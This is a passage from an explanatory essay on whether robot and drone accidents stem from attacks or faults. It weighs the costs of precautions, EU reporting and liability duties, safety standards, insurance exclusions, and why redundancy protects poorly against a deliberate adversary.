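Doing both is cheapest when the probability of an attack is between 3 and 97.5 per cent, so within that range the company can choose its response without knowing the cause. Below 3 per cent, it should only repair the robot. Skipping the repair is worthwhile only above 97.5 per cent, and even then it would be unwise if the attacker had exploited a bug, because the bug needs fixing whoever triggered it.

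The lower limit depends on how much damage a further attack could do. If the expected damage were 20 million euros, the company should respond to a possible attack once its probability reaches 0.3 per cent. If the expected damage were 200,000 euros, the limit would be 30 per cent.

A reliable verdict would still save money. At a probability of 10 per cent, a company that knew the cause at once would pay 5,000 euros in nine cases out of ten and 60,000 in the tenth, an average of 10,500. Doing both costs 65,000, so the verdict is worth up to 54,500 euros. But it has to arrive on the first day, because after a month-long investigation the company has already either paid for the precautions or run the risk.

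Some steps make sense at almost any probability of an attack. Copying the logs takes a technician perhaps an hour and also helps diagnose a fault. It has to be done soon, because some drones start deleting old log entries within days.

### Duties under EU law

EU law treats the question of an adversary differently from one duty to the next:

| Duty | Applies from | Does it depend on an adversary? |
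|---|---|---|
| Protect safety software and record changes to it (Machinery Regulation) | 20 January 2027 | No |
| Design controls to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts (Machinery Regulation) | 20 January 2027 | It concerns possible adversaries, before any accident |
| Report an exploited vulnerability (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 | Yes |
| Report a severe security incident (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 | No, but the manufacturer must state any suspicion |
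| Report a serious incident (AI Act) | For AI in machinery, through new rules due by 2 August 2028 | No |

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive. Its consolidated text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software or configuration. Covering both kinds is sensible because nobody can tell, when a change is made, which kind it will turn out to be. On a machine covered by the regulation, a gain change like the one that brought down the delivery drone would have to leave a trace. The requirement does not mention sealing the evidence or identifying who made the change, so it falls well short of requiring tamper-evident records.

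Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. A manufacturer can hardly argue that an attack was unforeseeable if someone had already published the method. It is less clear whether an employee of the robot's owner counts as a third party.

The regulation also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software that must cover five years after each upload. For machines whose behaviour develops through learning, data on the software's safety-related decisions must be available for one year. Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine conforms to the rules. They could be very useful after an accident, but the provision gives an injured person no right to see them.

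The duties cover new products. Dealers may keep selling machines that were lawfully on the market before 20 January 2027, so investigators will encounter robots without such records for many years. According to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the certification company Intertek, the July 2026 changes to EU law on AI did not move that date.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network or another device. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its full requirements for products, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act's text on EUR-Lex exempts medical devices, type-approved vehicles and certified aviation products. It therefore does not apply to surgical robots in clinical use or most self-driving cars, but it would normally cover a robot vacuum cleaner or a Unitree Go2.

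A manufacturer must report an "actively exploited" vulnerability within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, give details within 72 hours and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Laflamme's demonstrations on the G1 would not count if the robots' owners had agreed to them. The same bug would become reportable once Unitree had reliable evidence that an attacker had used it to break into a customer's robot.

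Under this condition, a manufacturer that attributes an accident to a fault and looks no further never obtains the evidence that would oblige it to report an exploited vulnerability. Star, a consultancy, reports that official guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A careless assessment could delay that moment for a long time.

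The duty to report severe incidents closes part of the gap, because it depends on what happened to the product. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect the availability or integrity of important functions or data. The first report is again due within 24 hours and has to state whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The manufacturer doesn't need a verdict at that stage, since the likely root cause is not due until the final report, a month after the 72-hour notification. Under the Act, reporting does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

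Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, this duty depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the harm, regardless of whether an attacker played a part. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that retrains its model overnight and sends the new version to every robot could break this rule even if it means well.

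For now, Article 73 does not directly apply to AI in machinery. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these systems out of most of the AI Act in July. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a surgical robot that injures a patient falls under the reporting rules for medical devices.

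For the remaining high-risk systems, the date is unclear. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and providers presumably won't have to report incidents with high-risk systems before then. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission has published only draft guidance on such reports.

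### Standards and insurance

Feng and colleagues describe ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, as part of a tradition that aims to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. The standard therefore covers an intruder who can change a speed limit, but not one who only copies the robot's maps.

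In insurance, the verdict can decide who pays. The Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause (CL380), which London insurers introduced for marine policies in 2003, excludes losses to which the use of a computer or other electronic system "as a means for inflicting harm" has contributed. Policies for robots may use other wording, but under this clause coverage can depend on intent. The exclusion probably applies if someone jams a drone's satellite signal to make it crash, but probably not if the van driver causes the same crash with the same radio signal while trying to hide from an employer.

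The exclusion can also apply when an attacker exploited a manufacturer's bug, because the attack only has to contribute to the loss. But it probably wouldn't apply if someone left a box on the pavement to steer a delivery robot into the road, since a box is not an electronic system.

In English law, the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion more likely than not applies. In the invented drone show example, the recorded jamming signal alone falls just short of that standard, at 48 per cent, while the trace to an unlicensed transmitter easily meets it. Courts do not decide cases on such numbers alone, but the trace would make the insurer's position much stronger. The insurer also has a financial interest in finding an attacker, while the owner has one in finding a fault.

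### The case for ignoring the cause

Some engineers think this focus on adversaries is misplaced. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, propose analyzing the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable rather than the threats to it. There are usually far more possible threats than losses that matter, and designers control the system but not the attackers.

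Their method treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then looks for control actions that could lead to them. An action can be unsafe if the controller issues it, fails to issue it, issues it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. The analyst asks what could cause each unsafe action only in the last step, which covers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

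The warehouse robot acts unsafely if it keeps driving when the pallet blocks its path. The designer could add a bumper switch that cuts motor power on contact, or make the robot slow down when its sensors disagree. Either measure helps whether a laser or a reflection hid the pallet, and nobody has to find out which. The hazard analysis in *SAFE and Secure* similarly separates an error's effect on a component from the error's cause, so that one framework covers both faults and attacks.

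This is a strong argument about design. Failsafes already work this way, reacting to symptoms rather than causes. It also avoids a common weakness of security work, in which a team defends against one imagined attacker and overlooks a simpler way the same accident could happen.

A related idea in computer science is Byzantine fault tolerance, named after a puzzle about generals who have to agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. A computer with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different partners. In the early 1980s Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed how the other computers can still reach agreement.

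Three computers are not enough. Suppose A tells B to brake and tells C to drive on. B then receives "brake" from A, and a message from C that A's order was "drive on". B cannot tell whether A sent two different orders or C passed on a false one. With a fourth computer, B receives another report and can follow the majority. In general, if the messages carry no signatures, tolerating $f$ arbitrary faults takes

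$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

computers. The proof makes no use of the reason for the contradictory messages. A damaged memory chip and an intruder count the same, as long as no more than $f$ computers are affected.

### What an adversary changes

That last condition is where the comparison breaks down. Suppose a robot has four such computers, each with a probability $q$ of 1 in 1,000 of failing in a given month. The system can lose control if two or more fail. If they fail independently, the probability is about

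$$\binom{4}{2} q^2 = 6 \times 0.001^2 = 0.000006$$

or 6 in a million. Now suppose all four run the same software, and in 1 month out of 10,000 an attacker uses a flaw in it. The attacker can take over all four computers as easily as one, so the probability of losing control through an attack is 100 in a million. The backups give excellent protection against independent faults and almost none against this attack.

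Giving the four computers different software helps, because the attacker then needs at least two flaws. It does not help against a laser that hides a pallet from the only LiDAR, because all four computers receive the same false reading and output the same wrong result, that the path is clear.

Ordinary causes can also make several backups fail at once, as the wind did with 427 drones in Melbourne. Engineers can measure how often gusts exceed a limit and design for that, but an attacker has a reason to search for a flaw that all the backups share.

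Failure statistics are unreliable for the same reason. If a company's robots have worked for a total of 2,000 robot-years without a certain kind of accident, and such accidents occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per robot-year, then

$$e^{-2000\lambda} \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \le 0.0015$$

with 95 per cent confidence. For a fleet of 1,000 robots, that means at most 1.5 accidents a year on average. For worn brakes this is a useful forecast, provided the robots keep doing similar work and do not age much. For attacks the calculation is just as correct about the past, but the rate can change overnight. A fleet of G1s with no attack on record by early August 2026 would have had the same reassuring figure on the day after Laflamme disclosed how to take one over.

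Netkachova and Bloomfield write in *Security informed safety* that "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They argue that increasingly sophisticated attackers and readily available simple attacks disrupt both the approach and the pace of traditional safety engineering. A safety case that was sound when the robot left the factory may need revision whenever someone publishes a new flaw.

Adversaries also react to repairs. If ten different faults each cause one accident a year, an engineer who removes one can expect nine accidents the following year. If a single attacker causes ten accidents a year and has ten ways in, closing one may change nothing, because the attacker can use another. The Maroochy intruder likewise switched to a new station number when Yager blocked the old one.

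Young and Leveson could reply that every attack must end in one of the same few unsafe actions, so a good safeguard against those actions stops them all. This is convincing if the safeguard is out of the attacker's reach, but much less so if it is a speed limit stored in the computer the attacker controls. The emergency stop on the ABB arm was out of reach because it was wired directly to its own safety board. A designer can therefore ignore the cause of an unsafe action, but has to consider whether someone could disable the protection against it.

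### How certain each decision has to be

A person who sees a robot arm swing towards a colleague should press the emergency stop without first working out the cause. This assumes that stopping is safe. The Machinery Regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. Where a stop is necessary, it must not create additional risks, and it may have to trigger protective movements. A walking robot that would topple onto someone if its joints locked may need to make a controlled crouch, for example. Its designers have to decide this in advance, and they should then also consider whether an attacker could trigger the crouch on a staircase.

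Saving the evidence requires hardly more certainty than stopping the robot does. In the delivery robot example, a 3 per cent probability of an attack was enough to justify isolating the fleet and replacing its keys.

The company needs a better answer about the cause before it returns the robots to service. After a fault, it can replace the part, test the robot and restart it. After an attack, a passed test shows only that the robot works when the intruder isn't interfering, so the company also needs to know how the intruder got in, though not necessarily who it was. Prevention also depends on the verdict, because a lower wind limit does nothing against a jammer, and a new key helps only if there was an attack.

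Some legal claims depend on the verdict, and others don't. An insurer that relies on an exclusion like CL380 has to show that an attack was more likely than not, and a criminal court needs far stronger proof, including proof of who did it. But an injured person may not have to settle the question. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, does not let manufacturers reduce their liability for a defect because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. If a robot lurches and injures someone because an attacker's message overran an unchecked buffer, that person can claim compensation for the defect even if the attacker has not been identified.
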